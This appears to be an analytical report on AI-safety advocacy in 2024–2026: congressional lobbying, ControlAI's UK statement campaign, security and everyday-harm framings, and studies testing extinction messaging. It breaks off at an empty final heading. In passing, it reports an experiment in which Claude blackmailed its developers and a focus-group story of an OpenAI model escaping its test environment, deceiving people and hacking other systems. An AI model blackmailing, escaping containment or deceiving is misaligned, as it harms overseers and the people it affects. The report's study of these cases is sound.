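Most of the work consists of short meetings with aides. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, described the routine in a public fundraising appeal in spring 2025. In half-hour meetings, his staff explained the danger and offered to introduce aides to technical experts, friendly companies or worried constituents. He found that offices often asked what other groups thought of a proposal, because few will back a bill that looks likely to fail. To meet aides who didn't know the center, his team held happy hours and panels on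 subjects such as AI and music.

A lawmaker's office that trusts a group may let it edit a bill, and changing one clause can determine whether a new safety office controls its own money. Some groups also write whole bills in advance. The center published one in April 2024 and revised it a year later to appeal to Republicans, with more private auditors and less bureaucracy.

Experts can put the argument about catastrophic risk on the record by testifying. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, told a Senate panel about existential risks from AI, especially biological ones. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator, said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The following April, Romney and three colleagues proposed federal oversight of the largest models. They turned the proposal into a bill that December, but it did not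 pass, and Romney left the Senate a few weeks after the bill was introduced. This is still the clearest link between a witness's testimony and draft legislation in these years.

Funders can also pay for staff inside government, because a 1970 law lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first Horizon fellows. The Politico investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Chuck Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Horizon said it pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. One of the three fellows also worked mainly on biosecurity, so counting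 every fellow as a lobbyist for catastrophic risk would exaggerate the effort.

Outside organisations also advise government agencies and sometimes provide them with tools. According to Borderlon, RAND played a key role in drafting President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. CAIS built HarmBench, a standard set of tests for whether people can trick a model into harmful behaviour. CAIS reported in its 2024 review that the American and British AI safety institutes relied on HarmBench when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

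### What the groups did in 2024

The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of CAIS, formally launched in Washington in July 2024 with a senator, a congressman and more than 100 guests. It co-led a letter in which over 80 organisations asked Congress to fund AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute. It also organised a letter from members of both parties and credits itself with helping to win $10 million for the institute. Siviq, which compiles nonprofits' tax filings, puts the fund's spending at $2.39 million in 2024, about 17 times the 2023 figure. Some of that was spent on California's SB 1047, so the total overstates what the fund spent on lobbying in Washington.

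The Center for AI Policy reported 406 congressional meetings in its first two years. Green-Lowe wrote that his staff met with most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. At that pace, 406 meetings over six to eight quarters would cover only 50 to 70 people, while Congress has 535 voting members, each with an office. The center may have reached the most important aides, but it can't have stayed in regular contact with Congress as a whole.

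Late in 2024 the center organised a letter from twelve groups urging Congress to pass AI bills that had already cleared committees. According to SIIA's *11 Group Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills 11.21.24* (2024), some of the bills would have supported NIST's work on responsible AI and others would have set rules for the government's own use of AI. The requests were realistic, but none of the bills described in the letter would have required a private developer to prevent a catastrophe.

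Companies spent far more, mostly to persuade lawmakers that strict rules were unnecessary.

| Organisation | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | $483,720 | Disclosed lobbying, late 2023 to early 2025 |
| Anthropic | $720,000 | Federal lobbying, 2024 |
| OpenAI | $1.76 million | Federal lobbying, 2024 |
| CAIS Action Fund | $2.39 million | All spending, 2024 |
| IBM | $5.6 million | Lobbying Congress on all issues, 2023 |
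| Meta | $24 million | Lobbying on all issues, 2024 |

The figures for the two AI laboratories come from *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). The center's total, from Legis1, is approximate because the same page lists a larger amount for one of its lobbyists than for the whole organisation. IBM and Meta lobby on many subjects besides AI, but the safety groups were still clearly outnumbered. Max Tegmark told ABC News that competing with company lobbyists was like trying to explain something in the front row of a heavy metal concert. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House task force on AI, told Politico in 2024 that his colleagues no longer expected "an army of evil robots".

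### How to measure work that avoids publicity

A group that works in private often can't prove what it achieved. Green-Lowe said three congressional offices had accepted his center's edits, but he would not name them because that would breach Washington etiquette. In April 2023 Alstott sent a licensing proposal to a network of policy groups, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional aides, and asked recipients to keep it off the internet. The remaining evidence of influence is what lawmakers later say in public and which policies officials keep when nobody is pressing them.

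Congress's own documents suggest that the lobbying had little effect in 2024. After holding months of briefings, Schumer published a road map for AI legislation in May. The road map and its supporting material mentioned existential risk once, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*. In December, the House task force released a 273-page report. Green-Lowe complained in *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* that the word "catastrophic" appeared in it only once, in a footnote. He had an interest in calling for more action, but his count can be checked against the report.

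The road map is a particularly hard test of the fellowships' influence. An anonymous researcher who disliked that influence had told Politico, in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, that funded staff kept the message "constantly in your face". If so, the message should have been strongest in the offices of Schumer's three lieutenants. Yet one of them, Todd Young, said in 2024 that people grew more comfortable with existing policy as they learned more about the models. The fellows may have prevented an even weaker road map, but nobody has published a comparison of offices with and without them.

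### What members of Congress said in public

Roll Call reported in June 2024 that only "a handful" of lawmakers planned to press the issue. It named eight members of Congress behind proposals to restrain advanced or dangerous AI. Romney's group wanted safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs wanted a human involved in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed licences for advanced models. Lieu said he remained worried about existential risk but that he and his colleagues were "still gathering data".

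A year later, members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party spoke much more bluntly. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a June 2025 hearing at which seven of them raised the dangers of advanced AI or ways to limit them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any mental task.) Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, announced a bill that would require AGI to follow human values and laws. Jill Tokuda, also a Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of its AI and create an independent actor. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, thought the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members. Others asked about AI that automates AI research, outside checks on safety standards, and an agreement modelled on the Geneva Conventions.

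None of the seven members at the hearing was among the eight that Roll Call named across Congress, and several were now discussing loss of control instead of misuse. Seven members is not an increase, however, and Transformer picked the most striking excerpts from a hearing that, it noted, was still mainly about beating China. Transformer also admitted that its hopes for a lasting shift might be "wishful thinking", since Congress was also considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

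Inside lobbying deserves some of the credit, because members addressed their sharpest remarks to Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. His testimony may have drawn out the fear that Johnson described. However, Neal Dunn cited an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude blackmailed its developers, a finding that would have reached Congress without any lobbyist. A transcript alone can't separate the effects of the witness, the news and members' existing beliefs.

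A later review used one language model to search the web for statements on AI by every member of Congress. It used a second model to score how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how far rivalry with China shaped their views. The review found no substantial quotations for 151 members and judged that roughly 20, or about 4 percent of Congress, took AGI seriously.

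That number is a weaker measure of concern about catastrophic risk than it seems. The published list has 21 names, and it describes seven of them as concerned mainly or only with winning the race against China, or as not clearly worried about safety. Some of the evidence was also thin. Eric Burlison qualified for saying that AI would be among the century's most important technologies, which a person could believe without expecting AGI. Dan Crenshaw qualified because he had hosted Eliezer Yudkowsky on a podcast in 2023.

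The June hearing is a rough check on the list. Of the seven members Transformer quoted or described, the list includes Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Nathaniel Moran but not Johnson, Dunn, Ro Khanna or Seth Moulton. Tokuda is there largely because of her question at that hearing, so omitting Johnson seems inconsistent. The author checked many quotations and some scores by hand but called the scores noisy. A bigger problem is that the review has no counterpart from 2023 or 2024, so it shows that serious interest was rare when the author ran it but not whether interest had grown.

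By April 2026, members were voicing fear with less prompting from advocates. At a House roundtable, many worried about Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office. Beall also spoke there, but members attributed their alarm to the model, and the account does not show that anyone had briefed Crane beforehand.

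### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

The best-documented lobbying campaign was in Britain, where ControlAI asked the politicians it briefed to publicly support a statement. That request makes the campaign's private work unusually easy to check. The statement begins by citing the warning about "the risk of extinction from AI", says that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security, and asks the government to regulate the most powerful AI.

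García Martínez recalled in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that her team began with no contacts in Parliament. Early advisers warned her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to politicians and the rest to aides alone. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, she found that supporters introduced their colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange.

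By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Of the supporters, 93 sat in the two Houses at Westminster, roughly 6 percent of their members, and the other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The full count comes from an assessment by members of Torchbearer Community (2026), a group that works with ControlAI. They declared a conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on a draft.

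They also reported that 48.5 percent of politicians who had not already signed did so after a meeting. At that rate, the campaign's 160 or so meetings would have produced about 78 signatures. The remaining 45 or more must have come some other way, such as by email or before a meeting began. Constituents' emails probably account for only five to ten. Some of the rest may have come through colleagues, as García Martínez suggests, but others may have come from politicians who already agreed and needed only an invitation.

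The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest, at about 94 politicians a year with roughly three staff:

125 ÷ 16 months × 12 ≈ 94 a year

94 ÷ 3 ≈ 31 a year for each member of staff

This comparison favors ControlAI in two ways. First, it sets the first sixteen months of ControlAI's campaign against another campaign's average over 40 years, and a new campaign can start with the most receptive politicians. Second, the statement is a less demanding request than claimed. It asks the government to deliver on an existing promise, so signing is fairly safe for members of the governing party. The statement also doesn't mention prohibiting superintelligence, which ControlAI now wants, so it would be wrong to count all 125 as supporters of a ban.

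ControlAI gained signatures more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. It passed 100 supporters in about December 2025, after a year of adding roughly eight a month, and then added about 25 by May, or about five a month. García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", which may be true of speeches.

Besides signing, supporters raised the issue in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, one on an international moratorium. In March Alex Sobel, an MP who supports the campaign, tabled an amendment drafted with ControlAI's input. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report on threats including superintelligence. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by May.

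These results are much more specific to catastrophic risk than a general speech about AI. But systematic briefings began only in November 2024, so it is hard to credit them with preserving attention to the risk that year. García Martínez also concedes that deepfakes and the visible pace of AI made politicians more receptive. If ControlAI published the date of each briefing, researchers could better test its influence by checking Parliament's official record to see whether members it briefed early raised the subject before similar members it briefed later. Without that comparison, the strongest evidence of ControlAI's influence is its specific contribution to the text of Sobel's amendment.

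### What survived the change of administration

The 2023 executive order was probably the largest American success for inside lobbying, but it lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it on his first day in office. Green-Lowe treated this as proof that advocates should concentrate on Congress, which rarely repeals its own laws. However, Congress had not passed any law of the kind he wanted.

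The US AI Safety Institute lasted longer, but the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The center kept the job of making voluntary testing agreements with companies. Its stated priorities were cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and the security of foreign AI systems. The federal government therefore still had an office working on misuse that could kill many people, but loss of human control was not a listed priority.

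Britain had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February, under a government in office since the previous July, so Trump alone does not explain the new American name. Two governments with very different politics dropped the word "safety" within four months. Both kept teams that could test advanced models. For insiders, that may matter more than the name, because a future official who becomes worried will have staff who know how to look for the danger. The public would have less reason to connect either body with the warnings of 2023.

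### Prepared allies, but few voters

Supporters of inside lobbying argue that its value appears only when something alarming happens. Green-Lowe wrote that when Congress panicked in spring 2023, the safety movement had neither a concrete policy to offer nor a network to promote it. His center wanted a bill and trusted contacts ready for the next such moment. This closely matches Kingdon's theory of the policy window. Sobel's amendment also fits the theory, as does a research bill from Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, on AI that develops its own objectives. According to *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Sherman's office, he consulted Nate Soares of MIRI, who had co-written a best-selling book on the danger. An outside campaign may therefore have made that conversation possible.

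The center had a complete bill and had held hundreds of meetings, but it was winding down at about the time of the June 2025 hearing. Green-Lowe had warned that unless it received new money within 30 days, the center would close and its relationships in Congress would suffer. Donors tended to prefer research to advocacy, but the center had also hired too quickly and lost two founding members early. If preparation is the main benefit of private work, a group that closes as interest returns loses much of that benefit.

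The center had few public supporters to call on. Its network of student groups reached 25 colleges, and it had hoped to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn. Green-Lowe found that talk of banning or pausing superintelligence drew "blank stares" from aides, so the center asked for audits instead. Audits were a sensible request in a meeting, but they didn't give voters a simple demand to repeat.

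Some advocates have since tried to give politicians an electoral reason to listen. Public First Action, which is tied to political committees supporting candidates in both parties, had raised $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That is more than 160 times the lobbying spending the Center for AI Policy disclosed. Public First Action's organisers attributed the fundraising surge to a backlash against the AI industry's election spending, which began after the dip.

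## Recasting the risk as security, competition or everyday harm

In 2024 some advocates presented catastrophic AI risk as a national security problem, because congressional aides all know what a weapon of mass destruction is but might not understand talk of pausing superintelligence. Others started from harms that people could already see, such as deepfakes, lost jobs and chatbots that befriend children.

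### Weapons, theft and loss of control

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris began briefing American officials about AI in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said that another department was responsible. The exception was a State Department bureau, where the brothers' security argument reached officials who already dealt with biological, chemical and nuclear dangers. In November 2022 the department commissioned a $250,000 report from the Harrises' four-person company, Gladstone AI.

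Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, compared the risks of advanced AI to those of weapons of mass destruction. They warned about weaponisation, in which someone uses AI to carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and about loss of control, in which a system escapes every human effort to contain it. Their security language did not replace the older warning about human extinction, since a footnote defines catastrophic risks to include events that lead to it.

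The remedies also came from arms control. Harris and colleagues wanted export controls on AI chips, a licensing agency, criminal and civil liability, and eventually a treaty with an international agency to verify it. They measured the margin of safety by "breakout" time, the time someone starting from nothing would need to train a model equal to the best available. Their example rules aimed to keep that time at 18 months for a model like GPT-4, even under worst-case assumptions. They also suggested that Congress ban training above a computing threshold, which a new agency might set just above the level used to train the leading models of the day.

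Gladstone released the report on 11 March 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. TIME had an early copy, and CNN followed with Egan's *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*. *AI Safety Action Plan*, a post welcoming the report on the day of its release, already described the coverage as extensive. National news outlets therefore put extinction in their headlines for at least a few days during the supposed dip. The State Department's name probably helped, although the report's first page says the views are the authors' own.

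The proposals did less well. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the training ban without some outside shock. Mark Beall, the third author, had by then left Gladstone to start a political committee to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024, but Congress passed no such law.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness". He expected superintelligence by the end of the decade and thought it would decide the balance of power between the United States and China. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) listed his most striking predictions, including that American laboratories would leak their key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. *Summary of Situational Awareness*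 explains that he also saw theft as a safety problem, because American precautions would be mostly irrelevant if someone else could steal a finished model and run it without those precautions.

Aschenbrenner considered loss of control a difficult but probably solvable technical problem, and the chapter abstracts published by Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) include the warning that "failure could easily be catastrophic". But in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on China, he wrote that the free world's survival was at stake in the race. He expected the US government to be running its own project by 2027 or 2028. He had also founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence, so he stood to gain if people believed his forecast of enormous growth. That interest is a reason to check the forecast, but it has little bearing on whether the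 danger is real.

Gladstone and Aschenbrenner began from much the same facts, feared theft, weapons and uncontrollable systems, and wanted the state to step in. Gladstone argued that governments should cap AI and agree on international limits, while Aschenbrenner argued that America should build it first, under tight security. They differed mainly over whether China could be brought into an agreement before someone built superintelligence.

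### Mark Beall's two races

Beall showed most clearly how to move from competition with China to loss of control when he testified to a House committee in June 2025. He began with something its members already believed. He said they were probably numb to headlines about America's AI race with China, but he was grateful for those headlines because they showed that the country had partly woken up.

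Then he corrected the count to two races. The first was the familiar commercial race for economic, military and political advantage. The second was the race towards superintelligence, one of "humanity against time and our own creation". Members had already accepted that AI was a contest, and now they heard that China was not their opponent in the second race.

His recommendations followed the same pattern. He wanted to stop the Chinese military from buying or stealing American technology, and to spread American AI quickly through "deregulation and acceleration". He turned to the superintelligence race only after that, saying it could not be won, "only survived". He compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis and proposed a narrow dialogue with Beijing, which might lead to a treaty if each side could verify what the other was doing.

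A witness who opened by proposing a treaty might have sounded soft on China. Beall had spent most of his time taking a hard line on China, which made members more willing to hear about a treaty. Several members went on to discuss losing control of AI at that hearing, so at least some of them had followed his argument about the second race.

The weakness is that the two races use the same companies, chips and models, so speeding up the commercial race also brings superintelligence closer. Beall did not explain how to avoid this. He also warned about superintelligence "in the wrong hands or without guardrails", but a member who remembered only the "wrong hands" could reasonably conclude that America should hurry.

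### Did the security argument feed the race?

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critical essay, argues that describing a race as unavoidable can help cause one, because each government that believes the story acts on it. The essay draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who studied why states failed to remove the existential threats of the twentieth century. He argued that governments kept treating those threats as problems of national defence, to be met with force and deterrence, when they could have treated them as threats to humanity as a whole.

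Some military readers took up both parts of Aschenbrenner's message. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, urges the military profession to help the free world "win the AGI race and avert existential risks". The article keeps catastrophic risk visible but treats it as something to deal with while winning, so it could leave readers more aware of the danger and also more determined to race towards it.

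It is harder to show that Aschenbrenner's argument changed policy. The Senate working group that favoured an American lead over China published its plans in May 2024, a month before his essay, and rivalry with China was already an old theme in Washington. He may have described a more dramatic end to the race without doing much to speed it up.

Among voters, worry about China doesn't seem to lead only to opposing AI regulation. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial as they listened to messages. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if America regulated itself, but that most of those men also supported a binding international agreement. Focus groups are too small to show how common this view is,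 but it is close to the position Beall was trying to create.

The security argument probably kept catastrophic risk visible to officials and defence specialists in 2024, but often only the risk from weapons. Romney's group of senators and, later, the renamed American testing centre concentrated on misuse. Engineered pandemics could be catastrophic, but an official could work on them for years without considering that an AI system might act against its developers.

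### Jobs, children and deepfakes

The everyday-harm argument starts from harm that has already happened to someone. Many of the people who make it have no interest in persuading anyone to worry about extinction. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, wants people to see AI as something that affects their "material lives", according to its *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy*. Such groups care about jobs and surveillance for their own sake, so their successes are not evidence that reframing keeps catastrophic risk visible.

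Those successes had also not produced a movement. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), a member of Social Change Lab, a British protest research group, called the protests over particular AI harms "disparate and localized". Each addressed a single harm, and they had not united behind a broader demand as the climate movement's causes had.

Search data show how strongly a single case can affect people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches about extinction peaked with the CAIS statement in May 2023 and were otherwise very low. Searches about suicide jumped in October 2024, when newspapers reported the death of Sewell Setzer, aged 14, and again in August 2025, when they reported the death of Adam Raine, aged 16. Searches about regulation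 stayed close to zero until the coverage of Raine's death, then rose.

Searches for "AI extinction" also rose a little that August. Trippenbach and colleagues treated the rise as incidental because it came with a much larger jump in searches about suicide. But if people who read about Raine then looked up extinction, that would be the progression their strategy depends on. Google's totals can't show whether the same people made both searches, and other AI news that month could have caused the smaller rise.

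### Which messages people say would move them

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages directly, in a survey of 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They used 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked which would make them most likely, and which least likely, to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

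This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces a choice so that people can't call every message very important. Each respondent saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, so each of the 18 appeared a little over three times on average. A message scores well if people often pick it as the best and seldom as the worst. A score near zero means they picked it as the best about as often as the worst.

Jobs came first, and the three messages about children also did well, with little difference between them. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk had the lowest average. Existential risk was worst or second-worst in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the abstract it was the weakest theme in every group.

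The weapons theme had a middling result, but it did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Since weapons of mass destruction are a catastrophic risk, people in this survey may have been put off by talk of human extinction or machines escaping control more than by the prospect of mass death. This mildly supports using the security argument, at least with conservative audiences.

A ranking also can't show how well any message works. Even if each of the 18 messages would persuade half the country to sign a petition, respondents would still have to choose a worst one each time, and some theme would come last. Respondents also didn't have to sign anything. Each theme had only three messages, and one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

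Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Campaigners are well placed to write realistic messages, but Seismic had already argued for reaching the public through everyday concerns. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a post by a communications professional sympathetic to the findings, describes the study as a single report arguing for one strategy.

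The team offered three psychological reasons for the result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. These are plausible, but the team acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that any of them applies to AI. The survey results would have been the same if people simply thought extinction unlikely.

A British experiment with a stronger design suggests something similar. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned to have different groups read about different AI harms and to test whether they would sign a petition. The trial, reported in March 2026, included 3,467 adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real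 petition for AI regulation.

An index score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent were willing to act. The petition total covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which reading led people to sign. Still, two teams using different methods in different countries both found that extinction ranked last among the themes. Anyone who wants signatures soon should probably begin with another theme. The order of the other themes was less consistent, with jobs first in America but well behind the environment in Britain.

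### What one article or talk can change

The blunt message does better in studies of belief. In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory gave each of 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands one of ten news articles or videos about extinction by AI, with 50 people per item. Participants answered the Observatory's open question about causes of extinction before and after. On average, 40 percent added AI to their list or moved it higher, with a range of 26 to 64 percent across the items. The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

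The Observatory repeated the test with 350 Americans in April 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky's blunt article in TIME raised the mean estimate by 11 points, more than any of the other six items. The next two raised it by 9 points, and with only 50 readers per item, the difference could easily be chance. Still, the result does not support the idea that blunt warnings make people dismiss the danger.

A newspaper article has less effect in ordinary life than these figures suggest. Everyone saw a warning, so there was no control group. People who have just watched a video about AI ending humanity can also guess the purpose of the next question, and may answer accordingly. The Observatory didn't check whether the change lasted.

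Its own tracking surveys suggest that the warnings often didn't stay in people's minds, or that few people saw them. Unprompted awareness was only three points higher a year later. If 40 percent of the people who saw a warning had kept AI on their list, heavy coverage that spring should have produced a larger rise. Persuading readers seems to be easier than reaching them or being remembered by them.

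Wilson ran a smaller pilot in which 100 people read one of four short explanations of catastrophic risk. Afterwards 79 percent said that they had become more concerned. The sample included 20 of Wilson's friends and relatives, and asking people how much a text has changed them invites a generous answer. Wilson also reported a "medium" effect size of 0.228 and took it to show how far the readings had shifted concern. That number in fact measures the differences between the four readings:

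f = √(F × 3/96) = √(1.67 × 3/96) = 0.228

The pilot divided 100 people into four groups. The differences between the groups were small enough to be chance (p = 0.18), so the pilot doesn't show which explanation advocates should use.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the best experiment, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. It consisted of three studies between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. One randomly assigned group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not tone.

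Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7 percent of the scale's range. That is a modest effect for five headlines, but it occurred in the middle of the dip, so the warning still worked on people who saw it.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test a common complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second study, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is consistent with the complaint. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance once they adjusted for the number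 of tests. In the larger third study, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The experiment shows that concern about one kind of AI risk doesn't push out concern about another in the same person's mind. Critics who worry about distraction could fairly object that participants were free to worry about every risk at once, so the result doesn't show what happens in newsrooms or Senate committees, where the subjects compete for front-page space and senators' time.

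The most recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections. The audience's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded rose from about 50 percent before the event to about 70 percent after it.

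That 20-point rise comes mostly from the answer choices. People picked from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40 to 60 percent range to the next one up. The mean rose by only 6.4 points, from 50.5 to 56.9, and 61 percent of people did not change their answer.

Self-selection is a larger problem. People chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they arrived far more worried than most. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that asked a similar question, the median answer was 5 percent. Only 89 of about 180 people in the room completed both surveys. If nobody else's view changed, the average change across the whole audience was about half as large:

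6.4 × 89/180 = 3.2 points

Changes in the audience's estimates varied with how familiar people were with the subject. Among 15 people who had heard only a little about it, 60 percent gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Among ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found the objections more persuasive, although two people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The newcomers' shift fits the Observatory's results, but they too had chosen to come, and they had just spent an hour with one of the book's authors.

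### Concern, action and belief

These experiments seem to disagree about whether warnings of extinction work. Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each team measured.

| Study | Main outcome | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Willingness to act, as a ranking | Other messages, judged by the same people |
| Social Change Lab | Willingness to act | Other messages, read by random groups |
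| Existential Risk Observatory | Belief that AI could cause extinction | The same people beforehand |
| Wilson | Self-reported change in concern | Other readings, given to random groups |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Belief about what AI could cause | A random group that read nothing |
| Kestin and Soares | Belief that AI will cause catastrophe | The same people beforehand |

Warnings about extinction are fairly good at persuading people but bad at getting them to act. Someone can believe that AI might end humanity and still see nothing useful to do about it. In The Argument's poll, most of the voters who expected extinction did not rank AI among their top issues. By contrast, a parent who signs a petition against companion chatbots has a clear demand but perhaps no opinion about superintelligence.

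In the first round of focus groups, Engagious found that people supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates who mainly want those measures could conclude that they don't need to mention catastrophe.

### Do everyday harms lead on to extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case for starting with jobs and children. They expect separate worries about AI to combine into a general demand for action, much as concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy combined into "the environment". Politicians would then pass laws that cover more than the harms that prompted them. For example, a law passed after a chatbot played a part in a suicide might require pre-release tests, independent audits and whistleblower protection. A regulator could later use the same powers against a system that helps make a pathogen.

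This argument contains two predictions. The first is that institutions built for small harms will be able to handle large ones, which could happen even if the public never heard about extinction again. The second is that people who get involved because of small harms will stay involved to address large ones, and only this would keep catastrophic risk in view. The team's evidence doesn't test either prediction, since its survey measured only which message people preferred. The team concedes that campaigns might get no further than age limits for chatbots.

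A former PauseAI organiser once believed the second prediction but gave it up. The organiser had hoped that supporters would behave like people who become vegan for environmental reasons and later accept the moral argument, but concluded after about a year that even the first step was failing. A Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI had about 80,000 members, and its managers agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright got little attention, and the organiser thought that even if they had succeeded, they would have built PauseAI's momentum in the wrong direction.

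The organiser now wants all messaging to lead with the risk of extinction, using current events as the occasion to raise it. When PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken promises made at the Seoul summit, the protesters used signs, speeches and even a comic sketch to present extinction as the reason to care.

This is one person's recollection of a few attempts, and the artists were a hard test because they already had a grievance, someone to blame and a remedy in copyright law, none of which required a pause. Parents might respond differently. But the account has an advantage over the surveys because it describes what people did when a real organisation asked them for something.

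People who favour emphasising everyday harms can also point to public action. A petition against a proposed data centre in Pennsylvania gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project, while PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. The comparison is not quite fair, since signing a petition takes much less time than attending a march. The petitioners also wanted to stop a building rather than draw attention to catastrophic risk.

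The focus groups come closest to testing the whole progression from present harms to future ones. In July, a script about jobs, data centres and children did not earn enough trust to introduce catastrophic risk, although Engagious had expected it to. The script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

For August, the firm replaced the three executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, deceived people and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

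That is useful evidence, but Engagious published no scores and changed more than one thing between the rounds. The August script also admitted that the subject sounded like science fiction, and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that AI is dehumanising. Still, the July result counts against relying on everyday harms alone. Participants needed an example of a machine getting out of control before they would take loss of control seriously, and in 2024 advocates had no example nearly as good.

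### What a decisive test would measure

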